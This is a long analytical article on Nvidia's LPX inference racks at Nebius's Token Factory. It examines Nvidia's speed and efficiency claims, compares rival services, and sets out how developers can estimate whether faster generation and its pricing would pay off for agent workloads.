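Nvidia's projections for LPX use a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, a scaled-up version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. At 4 bits each, its weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. They would just fit in the 1,024 gigabytes of memory on eight LPX racks, which contain 2,048 LPUs, with 24 gigabytes left for everything else. Four Rubin processors could hold the same weights, and a full NVL72 rack could hold 20 copies.

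Most large open models are mixture-of-experts models. Their FFN layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 in each such layer. This greatly reduces the bytes the hardware reads per token but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts.

Leaving attention on the graphics processors also saves little SRAM. StorageReview examined the published files of several open models and found that the feed-forward network (FFN) made up 95% to 99% of their size. The table uses StorageReview's parameter counts and the precision of those files, and rounds up to whole racks.

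| Model | FFN parameters | Bits per weight | FFN size | LPX racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 115 billion | about 4 | 57 GB | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 225 billion | 8 | 225 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.02 trillion | 4 | 510 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 669 billion | 8 | 669 GB | 6 |
| GLM 5 | 738 billion | 16 | 1,476 GB | 12 |

StorageReview estimates that DeepSeek R1 needs roughly five racks. It gives sizes in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than the decimal gigabytes used here. Five racks hold 640 decimal gigabytes, slightly less than the 669 that DeepSeek R1 needs. An operator could close that gap by storing some weights in fewer bits, and could halve the space GLM 5 needs by going from 16 bits to 8, as long as the answers stay good enough.

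These are minimum numbers for one copy of each model. They leave little or no room for working data and include no spare rack in case one fails.

### What this means for Nebius

If Nebius starts with only a few racks, its first LPX models will probably be small ones, such as Gemma 4 31B or GPT-OSS 120B, or large ones that use LPX only for drafting.

Nebius will also have to choose carefully which models to run on LPX racks. Some of Token Factory's models presumably get little traffic. An NVL72 rack can keep many models in its 20.7 terabytes of HBM and serve whichever ones customers request. An LPX rack holds only one or two mid-sized models, and Nebius earns nothing from its chips when nobody is using those models. The natural candidates are models with steady demand from customers who will pay extra for speed.

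ServeTheHome reports from Nvidia's talk that one LPX rack can generate 11,000 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B. If that is the total for all users, which the article doesn't specify, the rack could generate only about three answers at a time at 3,400 tokens per second each. Serving more users at once would then lower the speed for each.

Long conversations are another reason to keep the graphics processors. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 405B needs a KV cache of 15.75 gigabytes for one user with 64,000 tokens of context. For 32 such users, the caches would take up 504 gigabytes, nearly all the SRAM of four LPX racks, not counting the model's weights. In an NVL72 rack, they would fill about 2% of the memory. When attention runs on the graphics processors, longer prompts need more HBM but no additional LPX racks.

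Graphics processors are also better at reading prompts, where arithmetic matters most. An NVL72 rack can do about four times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an LPX rack, going by Hadidi's figures. Graphics processors also remain the cheaper choice for customers who can wait. In the model by Tschand and colleagues, systems with only graphics processors produced 1.1 to 2.1 times as many total tokens from the same power when users accepted slower text. Five months before the Groq licence, Davies and colleagues, all at Nvidia, had similarly found that systems built on ordinary stacked memory produce more tokens per dollar and per watt, while SRAM designs give each user more speed.

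Hadidi is more sceptical about splitting the generation phase. He modelled four types of accelerator, one of them based on LPX, and compared systems that separate attention from the FFN with systems that separate only the context phase from the generation phase. He found that the extra split didn't robustly increase the number of requests served on time per kilowatt, and most of his estimates slightly favoured systems without it. He has worked for d-Matrix, which designs rival inference chips, though he wrote the paper independently. He measured how efficiently a system meets a set target rather than how fast it can go, so his result doesn't rule out LPX for customers who want the highest possible speed.

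His advice to operators seems sound in any case. Companies buy hardware before they know which models they will run on it, and in his simulations buying early lost them a median of 36% of the achievable output. Changing how the models were laid out and how many chips did each job cut the loss to 9% on the same hardware. For Nebius, that would mean being ready to move LPX racks between arrangements as its models change. Drafting is probably the easiest arrangement to start with for very large models, since a small draft model can fit in one or a few trays while the large model stays on the graphics processors. The gain would depend on how often the large model accepts the draft model's guesses.

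## What the published speed figures measure

The speed figures in the LPX announcement are Nvidia's own comparisons and projections, except for one that Artificial Analysis measured on Nvidia's equipment. None comes from Token Factory. Press coverage often conflates four of them, though they differ in model, hardware and baseline.

| Figure | Produced by | Model and load | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
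| 3,400 tokens per second | Artificial Analysis | Gemma 4 31B, 100,000-token prompt, one request at a time | LPX system run by Nvidia | Measured |
| 4 times the nearest alternative | Nvidia | Same model and prompt length, but the rival was serving live traffic | LPX against a public endpoint, apparently Cerebras | Ratio of two measurements |
| Up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt | Nvidia | Hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters | Vera Rubin NVL72 with LPX against GB200 NVL72 | Projected |
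| Up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt | Nvidia | DeepSeek V4 Pro on the AgentX workload | Vera Rubin NVL72 without LPX against GB300 NVL72 | Company test result |

GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 are racks of 72 graphics processors from Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell. GB300 is the newer of the two.

### The 3,400-token record

The exact median was 3,431 output tokens per second, according to Nvidia's technical post, on a system that Nvidia had set up in its own data centres. StorageReview dates the measurement to 21 August, three days before the announcement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests, one at a time, to a private, pre-release endpoint that ran through Google Cloud. The use of Google Cloud seems to conflict with Nvidia's account, unless Google only relayed the requests.

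Artificial Analysis counts every model's output with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. This makes different models comparable, but the count may not match the number of tokens Gemma produces or a provider bills for.

Nvidia doesn't state the number format, the number of racks or whether the system used speculative decoding. It says that its own tests and those of Artificial Analysis found no loss of precision or quality, but this doesn't identify the format. One rack would have been enough, since the model fills only about a quarter of it at 8 bits per weight. Nvidia also doesn't say how long the system took to read the 100,000-token prompt or whether graphics processors did that part.

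Nvidia's coding results provide some indirect evidence of speculative decoding. On SPEED-Bench, a set of coding questions, the same model generated a median of 4,767 tokens per second, with a fifth of the tasks above 5,500. On hardware with a fixed schedule, plain generation should take about the same time per token regardless of the text. With speculative decoding, speeds would vary between tasks because the draft model guesses correctly more often on predictable text such as code. Differences in how the two tests count tokens could explain part of the gap between their results. If Nvidia did use speculative decoding, customers with less predictable text should expect lower speeds than its coding result.

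Artificial Analysis measured 3,382 tokens per second with a 10,000-token prompt, practically the same as with a 100,000-token prompt. The consistent speed may matter more to agent developers than the record does, because an agent's context grows as it works and a longer context usually slows generation. Nvidia expects the speed to hold at several hundred thousand tokens but has not published a measurement at that length.

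The speed of 10,996 tokens per second in Nvidia's Hot Chips talk came from an on-stage demonstration. Igor Arsovski, the Nvidia vice president who gave the talk, described it as "self-reported". Tom's Hardware treats it as a single-user speed, but ServeTheHome's wording could mean a total for several users. The number is of little use to a buyer until Nvidia clarifies which it is.

### The rival behind "4x"

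Nvidia's press release (2026) claims "4x faster responsiveness" than the nearest alternative platform, which it does not name. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), a Portuguese report, identifies the rival as Cerebras, at 882 tokens per second, and ServeTheHome also thought it looked like a Cerebras CS-3. Tom's Hardware gives 870 tokens per second for the next-fastest public endpoint. Nvidia's speed is about 3.9 times either figure, which rounds to the claimed 4x.

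The speed comparison favors LPX because Artificial Analysis tested it on a private endpoint, but tested its rivals on shared services that were handling other customers' requests at the same time.

Cerebras had also run the same model much faster less than two months before. On 29 June, Cerebras (2026) announced 1,851 tokens per second, citing Artificial Analysis, but didn't state the prompt length. If the prompt was 10,000 tokens, now the default in Artificial Analysis' tests, LPX was about 1.8 times as fast at that length.

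The longer prompt, heavier traffic, or both could have slowed Cerebras in August, and the published data can't separate the two effects. If the prompt was the cause, LPX has a real advantage for agents with long contexts, but if it was traffic, Nebius could lose much of its lead once a shared LPX endpoint gets busy.

### Two projections of efficiency that are easy to confuse

Throughput per megawatt is the number of tokens per second a system produces for all its users, divided by the power it draws. It determines how much a cloud company can sell from a data centre with a limited electricity supply, but customers never see it directly.

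Nebius repeats Nvidia's projection that Vera Rubin NVL72 with LPX will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of GB200 NVL72. On its product page, Nvidia labels the figure as projected and subject to change. According to a daily.dev summary of Nvidia's March technical post, the figure applies at 400 tokens per second per user, less than an eighth of the record speed. Buyers therefore can't expect 3,400 tokens per second at 35 times the efficiency.

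The ratio depends heavily on the speed at which the systems are compared. Every system produces fewer tokens in total as the operator demands more speed for each user, and at some speed its output falls almost to nothing. In an invented example, an old rack produces 1,000 tokens per second from a given amount of power at a modest speed per user, and a new rack produces 5,000, which makes it 5 times as efficient. Near the old rack's speed limit, the two might produce 50 and 1,750, and the ratio becomes 35. That ratio is correct, but few operators would have run the old rack at that speed.

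LPX also accounts for only part of the 35x gain, because the comparison includes the change from Blackwell to Rubin. In July, Nvidia reported that CoreWeave, running DeepSeek-R1, had measured 10 times as many tokens per megawatt on Vera Rubin NVL72 without LPX as on a Grace Blackwell rack. If the same gain applied to Nvidia's hypothetical model, LPX would account for a factor of about 3.5, though the true factor could be well above or below this.

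According to 快科技's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, the 30x figure comes from Nvidia's comparison of Vera Rubin NVL72 with GB300 NVL72 on AgentX, a workload from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The comparison doesn't involve LPX. StorageReview describes the workload as agentic coding with a 140,000-token context and notes that Vera Rubin's advantage widens as the speed per user rises. Nvidia published the figure alongside the LPX launch, so it is easy to mistake for an LPX result.

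快科技 reports that Nvidia also claimed up to 35 times lower cost per token in the AgentX comparison, which did not include LPX. This is separate from the 35x claim about power, which applies to systems with LPX. Dividing 35 by 30 does not give the gain from LPX, because the models, baselines and speeds all differ.

Nvidia calculates its "10x" revenue claim from its projected throughput and an assumed set of price tiers, so the claim depends on both the projection being accurate and customers paying those prices.

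### Speed for one user against output for all

A provider can let a few customers share a machine and give each of them fast text, or let many share it and give each slower text. The total is roughly:

total output ≈ simultaneous users × speed per user

Adding users raises the total output but slows each user's responses, because the machine must do more arithmetic and read more conversations' KV caches at each step. A developer who publishes as zhujun98 measured this on one B200 graphics processor running Nemotron 3 Super. The prompts were short, averaging about 345 tokens, and each answer had 256 tokens.

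| Simultaneous requests | Total output, tokens per second | Speed of each answer, tokens per second | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 589 | 156 | 0.12 seconds |
| 16 | 1,725 | 115 | 0.15 seconds |
| 64 | 4,000 | 71 | 0.47 seconds |

When the number of simultaneous requests rose from 4 to 64, total output rose almost sevenfold, while the speed of each answer fell by 55%. If the processor costs about the same per hour either way, each token costs almost seven times as much to produce with 4 requests as with 64.

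The curve for LPX could look quite different. Several users could share the coordination delay that probably dominates on a small model, so the speed might fall only slightly at first as users are added. But their KV caches would compete for scarce SRAM. Artificial Analysis tested one request at a time, so its figures don't measure either effect.

LPX makes higher speeds practical, but the operator still gives up total output to reach them. ServeTheHome reports that in the curves Nvidia showed at Hot Chips, moving more work to the LPUs raised the highest speed per user by up to five times, but total efficiency fell. The curves contradict Nvidia's launch blog, which says that graphics processors and LPUs together are designed to "eliminate the traditional tradeoff between speed and throughput".

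On a shared Token Factory endpoint, Nebius will decide how much speed per user to trade for more users on each rack. It has a financial reason to add users, but also a reason to limit their number, because they will be paying for speed. Nebius's post accurately describes the record as a speed "for a single user", but readers could easily take it for the speed that each Token Factory user will get. The record would be a better guide to the speed of a dedicated endpoint with little traffic, if Nebius offers one and configures it as Nvidia did.

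The speed of the same open model varies widely among public providers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, a comparison of companies that serve Gemma, lists SambaNova at 488 tokens per second, Modular at 290, FriendliAI at 139 and the slowest provider at about 9. The providers do not all use the same number format.

### The speeds of rival services

The rival figures below mix models and prompt lengths, so they show what customers can find elsewhere rather than a ranking.

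| Service | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Who produced the figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS 120B | over 4,400 | Cerebras | August 2026 |
| Cerebras | Gemma 4 31B | 1,851 | Artificial Analysis | June 2026 |
| Cerebras, 100,000-token prompt | Gemma 4 31B | 870 to 882 | Artificial Analysis | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | A new coding model | 1,000 | OpenAI | February 2026 |
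| GroqCloud | GPT-OSS 20B | 891 | Artificial Analysis | August 2026 |
| SambaNova, 10,000-token prompt | Gemma 4 31B | 488 | Artificial Analysis | August 2026 |

The OpenAI figure is the company's claim, repeated in a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026). The GroqCloud figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Groq*, which also lists Llama 3.1 8B at 645 tokens per second on GroqCloud. That model is about a quarter the size of Gemma 4 31B, yet it ran at less than a fifth of the LPX record speed. GroqCloud was using older LPUs, so this result doesn't predict how LPX will perform, but it does show that a public service built on LPUs can be far slower than 3,400 tokens per second.

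Nvidia's rival Cerebras announced the CS-4 on 18 August, six days before the LPX launch, and 快科技's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026) reported that shipments would start in the third quarter. The 4,400 figure is higher than Nvidia's record, but the two figures come from very different models. GPT-OSS 120B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, while Gemma uses all 31 billion.

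Cerebras says on its product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, that each new wafer is up to twice as fast as the last generation. If Gemma's speed also doubled, the June result would rise to about 3,700 tokens per second, slightly more than LPX reached with a 10,000-token prompt. The August result would rise to about 1,750, half the LPX speed with a 100,000-token prompt. The "4x" figure would then be out of date, though LPX could keep a clear lead on long prompts.

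Cerebras has also begun production use of its system pairing its own hardware with AMD's graphics processors. Talpade (2026) announced on 17 November, in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, that the combined system produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed. Nebius will therefore have to compete with a service that has improved since Nvidia made its comparison.

### The measurements that would settle the matter

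The most useful test would repeat the Artificial Analysis measurement on Nebius's public endpoint at different times of day and with different numbers of simultaneous requests. If the speed at busy hours stayed near 3,000 tokens per second, the record would fairly describe the service. If it fell to 1,000, LPX could still be worth buying, but several rivals would offer similar speeds. Nebius could publish speeds across the full range of loads, as zhujun98 did for a single processor.

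The tester should time the first token separately. At 3,400 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 0.15 seconds to write, so a one-second wait for the first token would matter far more than any further gain in speed. In the Gemma comparison, Modular's first answer token arrives after 6.4 seconds and SambaNova's after 6.8, although SambaNova generates text much faster. Cerebras reported 1.5 seconds in June. These times include the model's reasoning before its answer, which faster generation shortens. They also include the time to read the prompt, which for LPX depends largely on the graphics processors beside it.

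A median doesn't show how slow the slowest requests are, and agents are especially likely to encounter those because they make many calls. If one request in 20 is slow and an agent makes 40 calls in a row, the chance that it hits at least one slow request is 87%, assuming that slow requests occur independently. Fifty requests are too few to estimate the slowest 1% reliably, and the percentile Nvidia published for SPEED-Bench describes only the fastest fifth of the tasks. On 1 December, Nvidia (2026) reported that 95% of requests on LPX finished within 2% of the median time, but this was for models that return a single decision rather than a long answer. The fixed schedule should make generation similarly steady, but requests can still queue on a shared endpoint.

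The speed figures need to be read alongside prices, because Nebius can reach almost any speed by putting fewer customers on a rack. Artificial Analysis lists Gemma 4 31B at $0.11 per million tokens from two ordinary providers. The relevant comparison is Nebius's price for the same model on LPX, together with the speed its customers get when the endpoint is busy.

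## How to tell whether a workload would gain

Since faster generation saves only writing time, a developer can estimate the gain from LPX before Nebius opens the service, using a log of existing tasks and a short formula:

task time = sum over all calls of (waiting and reading time + output tokens ÷ speed + tool time)

Waiting and reading time runs from when the agent sends a request until the first token arrives, so it includes any queue and the context phase. Speed is the number of tokens per second after that. Tool time covers whatever the agent has to run before its next call. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses the same terms in its estimates for groups of agents. If some calls run in parallel, only the slowest branch counts toward the total time.

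### Log where the time goes

For each model call, the developer needs the times of the request, the first token and the last token, and the number of output tokens, including any reasoning tokens. For each tool call, the start and end times are enough. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, already save a timestamped log of every session, and Zhu, Jacob and colleagues published the software they used to analyse such logs in *TraceLab* (2026). For agents without a usable log, a simple alternative is a gateway between the agent and the model that records each request and passes it on. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues used one in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), and gave every run its own API key so that they could group the calls by task.

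The log should leave out the time the agent spends waiting for its user. This waiting made up 92% of the elapsed time in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, so including it would make any change in model speed look trivial. Time spent waiting for approvals is harder to separate. About 19% of the time around Codex's tool calls fell outside the tools' own running time, and the researchers suspect that people approving commands caused the longest of these delays.

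Published measurements of how agents divide their time vary greatly. Zhu and colleagues studied about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their normal work. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents scientific tasks such as predicting how RNA folds. Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code with open models, including Gemma 4 31B, on five benchmarks. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, compared three kinds of agent, and *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents from the startup of their software environment.

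| Source | Workload | Model's share of time | Tools' share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday coding | 41% | 60% |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Scientific coding | 27–46% | 54–73% |
| Choi and colleagues | Coding benchmarks | about 61% | 39% |
| Choi and colleagues | Web search | about 40% | about 60%, mostly waiting for web services |
| Choi and colleagues | Answering questions from a document store | about 38% | 62% |
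| Yuan and colleagues | Coding, data analysis, general assistance | 71–98% | 2–29% |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding, including start-up | 40–45% | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up |

Two other papers from July 2026 report shares within this range. *SPORK* (2026) puts the tools' share at 16% for tasks on business databases and 37% for web research, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) finds 13% to 48%, with up to 9% more for the agent's own software. Tools can take little of the time when an agent operates a desktop computer. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), planning and reflection, which are both model calls, took 76% to 96% of one such agent's time.

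Part of the variation comes from the speed of the models. On the hardware Yuan and colleagues used, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters generated about 30 tokens per second for each request, so generation took up most of the time. The models that Wiedmann and colleagues tested generated 70 to 127 tokens per second, and their agents also spent a lot of time running and fine-tuning scientific models. The percentages from these studies aren't reliable estimates for other workloads, because they depend on the model's speed, the tools and the task.

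Averages can also hide what a typical user experiences. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, tools account for 60% of total time, but the median request has only 0.3 seconds of tool time and 28.8 seconds of model time. Tool calls longer than a minute make up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time. Faster model responses would noticeably shorten most requests but save a much smaller share of total hours, so both effects are worth calculating.

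Model time includes reading the input as well as writing the output. Yuan and colleagues found that writing took at least 91% of model time, because their server kept the earlier conversation in its cache. On Codex, by contrast, the first token took an estimated 3.1 seconds to arrive. The median output of 184 tokens takes another 3 seconds to write at the median speed of 61 tokens per second, so even instant generation would only cut the time for such a call by about half.

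### Check that a suitable model is on offer

Nebius publishes a machine-readable catalogue of Token Factory's public models, which developers can read without an account. It lists each model's name, region, number format, maximum context and price. An LPX version should appear there unless Nebius offers it only on dedicated endpoints, which the catalogue doesn't cover.

OpenRouter's *Nebius Token Factory* (2026), a page from a service that resells access to many providers' models, listed 21 Nebius models in November. The list included Gemma 3 27B but not the newer Gemma 4 31B, the model behind the 3,400-token record. Nebius may offer models that OpenRouter doesn't list, but developers can't assume that Gemma 4 31B will be available. GPT-OSS 120B is listed and is small enough for one LPX rack. Most of the listed models for long coding tasks are far larger.

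A developer can test the quality of a model's answers now on an ordinary endpoint. Hardware should change a model's speed much more than its answers if the number format stays the same. If GPT-OSS 120B fails at a company's tasks at 100 tokens per second, it will also fail at 3,400 tokens per second.

### Estimate the gain

A hypothetical agent makes 40 calls in a row, each with 1 second of waiting and reading, 800 output tokens and 3 seconds of tool use. The waiting, reading and tool use take 160 seconds, whatever the output speed. The agent writes 32,000 tokens, which takes 320 seconds at 100 tokens per second, so the whole task takes 480 seconds.

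At 850 tokens per second, roughly the speed of the rival in Nvidia's "4x" comparison, the task takes 198 seconds. At 3,400 it takes 169. The first increase in speed saves 282 seconds, while the second, a fourfold increase, saves 28, or about 14% of the remaining time.

The table compares this case with two other invented ones. All three have 1 second of reading per call. The reasoning task has 5 calls of 20,000 tokens and 3 seconds of tool use per call. The slow-tool task has 40 calls of 500 tokens and 17 seconds of tool use per call, close to the averages in the logs from Zhu and colleagues.

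| Task | At 100 tokens per second | At 850 | At 3,400 | Time cut by going from 850 to 3,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-call agent | 480 s | 198 s | 169 s | 14% |
| Long reasoning, few tools | 1,020 s | 138 s | 49 s | 64% |
| Slow tools | 920 s | 744 s | 726 s | 2% |

The reasoning task is the kind of work that needs LPX speeds. A user will notice waiting 49 seconds for a difficult answer instead of 138, and the developer can't get that reduction by improving the tools. The 40-call agent would gain more from faster tools. Cutting tool time from 3 seconds to 1.5 per call would save 60 seconds, more than twice as much as going from 850 to 3,400 tokens per second.

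A workload with a high generation share today may still gain little from choosing the fastest hardware over other fast services. Suppose that generating text takes 85% of a task's time at 30 tokens per second, which is plausible for the setup of Yuan and colleagues. At 850 tokens per second, the task would take about 18% of its original time, and at 3,400, about 16%. Moving from the slow endpoint to any of several fast services could therefore provide nearly all of the gain.

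For very large models, though, 850 tokens per second may not be a realistic alternative. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. On AgentX, the agentic coding workload, none of the four graphics-processor systems with results could reach 200 tokens per second per user. If Nebius ran a model of that size on LPX, the developer's alternative would be much slower, and the gain could be closer to the move from 100 to 850. Nebius would need many racks to run a model that large.

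### Run a trial

Developers without access to a fast endpoint can still test whether one would help by slowing down the endpoint they have. Choi and colleagues recorded their agents' model calls, then replayed them with responses two and three times slower. In one setup, an agent that answered questions from a document store took only 1% longer when the model was three times slower, because it was waiting for processor time to search the documents. If a developer adds a delay to every model call and the task takes hardly any longer, a faster endpoint is unlikely to help.

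A proper trial should use real tasks. A single short prompt measures the endpoint under easy conditions, while an agent's context grows with every call. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* explains that AgentX replays real coding sessions for this reason, so the cache serves most of each request. A developer can do the same on a small scale:

1. Choose a few dozen finished tasks from the log, including some slow ones, with a way to check whether each result is correct.
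2. Run them with the same model on the ordinary endpoint and on the fast one, to isolate the effect of speed.
3. Run them with the model now in production too, if it is a different one.
4. Repeat every task several times, at busy and quiet hours, with as many agents running at once as in production.
5. Compare the median and the slowest 5% of task times, the success rate, the number of calls and the cost per successful task.

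The repetitions are necessary because an agent's results vary from run to run. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of their configurations five times and found that about 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same configuration. With one run per task, a developer could easily mistake luck for an effect of the endpoint.

A company that plans to pay for dedicated capacity should run at least the final trial on it. An ordinary dedicated endpoint may be enough. According to Nebius' *Run open models at production scale*, Sword Health, a healthcare company, cut its slowest responses from over 20 seconds to under 12 while moving from a 30-billion-parameter model to one with more than 200 billion.

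### What goes wrong and how it shows

**Queues.** An overloaded endpoint takes longer to produce the first token and generates each answer more slowly, although the agent's requests haven't changed. Yuan and colleagues reproduced this by raising the number of simultaneous agents on their server from 15 to 25. The conversations no longer fitted in memory, so the server had to read them again. The share of input it could take from the cache fell from 99% to 19%, and each request slowed from 30 tokens per second to 10.

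**If a fast model is too weak**, the log shows quicker calls but more of them, and the whole task takes as long as before. In tests by Wiedmann and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model wrote 81% faster than the largest but completed only 18% more steps per minute, because it took more and shorter steps. Yuan and colleagues found a more extreme case with Gemma 4 31B on data-analysis tasks. The model needed an average of 18 turns with reasoning turned on and 109 with it turned off, and one run without reasoning reached 786. Without reasoning, it repeatedly tried to edit files, and 95% of its 2,757 attempts failed.

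Developers may turn off reasoning to save tokens, so that setting is worth testing separately. Time per successful task is a better measure than time per attempt. If the agent detects each failure and starts again, a fast model that takes 169 seconds per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time averages 282 seconds per success. A slower model that takes 198 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time averages 220 seconds.

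**Rate limits.** The endpoint rejects requests with error code 429, or the agent pauses between calls to avoid that error. Nebius' *Rate Limits & Scaling* gives an example in which a customer starts with 60 requests and 400,000 tokens per minute. If average use stays at or above 80% of the limit for 15 minutes, the limit rises by 20%, up to 20 times the starting value. Each response includes the amount of the limit that remains.

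Faster generation makes these limits easier to hit. The 40-call agent makes 5 calls per minute at 100 tokens per second and 14 at 3,400. At the higher speed, it would exceed the starting limit of 400,000 tokens per minute if its calls averaged more than about 28,000 tokens. The median call in the data from Zhu and colleagues had a context of about 119,000 tokens. If Nebius counts cached tokens towards the limit, an agent making 14 calls of that size per minute would need more than four times the starting limit. In Nebius's example, the limit takes two hours of heavy use to grow that much. Nebius hasn't said whether LPX will have the same limits, but it sells higher ones under an enterprise plan.

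**Slow tools.** Model time falls as expected, but tool time rises and cancels part of the gain. This happens when several agents share the computer that runs their tools, because faster responses make them start their tools closer together. Choi and colleagues found that, on coding tasks, model responses that were three times as fast cut task time by 61% when the tools had eight processor cores, but by only a third when they had two.

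### Compare the prices

Nebius has no public LPX price yet, so the developer has to start from current prices. These are the November prices on OpenRouter for some of Nebius's models, in dollars per million tokens. The last column is the cost of the 32,000 tokens that the 40-call agent writes.

| Model | Input | Output | Output cost of the 40-call task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.32 |
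| GLM 5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.04 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | $0.30 | $0.90 | $0.03 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.02 |

CloudPrice, a site that tracks cloud prices, gives the same price for GPT-OSS 120B.

Suppose LPX costs $10 more per million output tokens than an 850-token service. The 40-call task then costs $0.32 more and finishes 28 seconds sooner. If a person paid $60 an hour is waiting for the result, the time saved is worth about $0.47, which is more than the added cost. The premium is worth paying as long as the person's time is worth more than about $41 an hour. If the agent runs overnight, or its user has switched to other work, the 28 seconds are worth almost nothing. Many users will have switched, since the task takes nearly three minutes even at the higher speed.

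The developer can calculate the highest premium worth paying, per million output tokens:

break-even premium = hourly value of the waiting time ÷ 3,600 × 1,000,000 × (1 ÷ slower speed − 1 ÷ faster speed)

At $60 an hour, this gives about $15 for going from 850 to 3,400 tokens per second, and about $147 for going from 100 to 850. The price depends on whether anyone is waiting, but not on tool time, which isn't in the formula. Slow tools make the gain a smaller percentage of the task, but the faster tokens still save the same amount of time.

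Nebius has charged for speed before. In January 2026, Nebius' *Token Factory pricing* listed "fast" and "base" versions of several models, with the fast ones costing roughly 1.5 to 3.3 times as much. DeepSeek R1, for example, cost $6.00 per million output tokens on fast and $2.40 on base. A $10 premium would raise GLM 5.3's output price to about 3.3 times its current level, at the top of that range. It would raise GPT-OSS 120B's to almost 18 times, so $10 is probably too high a guess for small models.

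The fast versions also cost more for input, and for most agents the input price affects the total cost more than the output price does. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, at list prices, output would have made up only 11% of their sessions' cost, rereading the cached conversation 60%, and new input the rest. If the 40-call agent sends 100,000 tokens with each call, it sends 4 million in total. At the January prices, the fast version of DeepSeek R1 would add $0.12 for the output and $4.80 for the input.

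Caching reduces the input premium but doesn't remove it. LLM Gateway's *Nebius AI API* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price for one Nebius model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash. With that discount and the 96% cache rate Zhu and colleagues measured, the extra input cost would still be about $0.67. A buyer should therefore ask Nebius for the LPX prices of new and cached input before looking at the output price.

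Some providers discount slower service. Doubleword, an inference company, charges full price for real-time answers but takes up to 50% off for background agents and up to 80% off for work that can wait about a day. Nebius charges half its base price for batch jobs. A developer could also buy a stronger proprietary model at standard speed. Google Cloud lists Gemini 4 Argon at $20 per million output tokens from 1 December 2026, while GLM 5.3 with a $10 premium would cost $14.40. For some tasks the stronger model will be worth more than the faster one, particularly if it needs fewer calls.

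### Keep a slower endpoint as a fallback

A developer who adopts LPX should keep an ordinary endpoint for the same model as a backup in case of an outage or a rate limit. That endpoint is also better suited to work that nobody is waiting for. Interactive requests can go to LPX, background agents to the ordinary endpoint, and overnight jobs to the batch service.

The program needs a rule for switching a task to the ordinary endpoint, such as after a 429 error or when the first token takes more than a few seconds. For dedicated endpoints, the rule should also cover the 404 error that Nebius documents for when the endpoint isn't ready and the 409 for when the requested capacity conflicts with what is available.

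Switching endpoints between tasks is usually better than switching in the middle of one. The new endpoint probably won't have the conversation in its cache, so it would have to process everything again at the full input price. For a 120,000-token conversation on GLM 5.3, that costs about $0.17, and the user has to wait during the processing. Switching back a minute later might mean paying again.

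The fallback should also use the same number format. Sending it a small share of normal traffic keeps it tested and lets the developer compare task times continuously. If the difference shrinks as Token Factory gets busier, the premium may no longer be worth paying.

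## How the deal fits Nebius's growth

Nebius earns most of its money by renting out computing capacity under long contracts, and demand exceeds what it can supply, so it could fill its data centres without LPX. The power and money it puts into LPX racks should therefore earn about as much as those contracts do, unless Nebius expects some other benefit from the racks.

### Where the money comes from

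On 12 November 2026 Nebius reported third-quarter revenue of $980.8 million, up 571% from $146.1 million a year earlier. 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026), a Chinese news item on the results, attributes $974 million of this, more than 99%, to the AI cloud. That category presumably covers both the bulk capacity Microsoft buys and small developers' spending on Token Factory. The reported figures don't separate out Token Factory's revenue, so an outsider can't tell whether it earns $5 million a quarter or $100 million.

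Nebius's reported revenue for the quarter was 68% higher than in the second quarter, but about $325 million of it was a one-time amount from a new partner arrangement, according to *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* (Phillips, 2026). Without that amount, revenue would have been about $656 million, which is only 13% more than in the second quarter but still four and a half times the figure of a year earlier.

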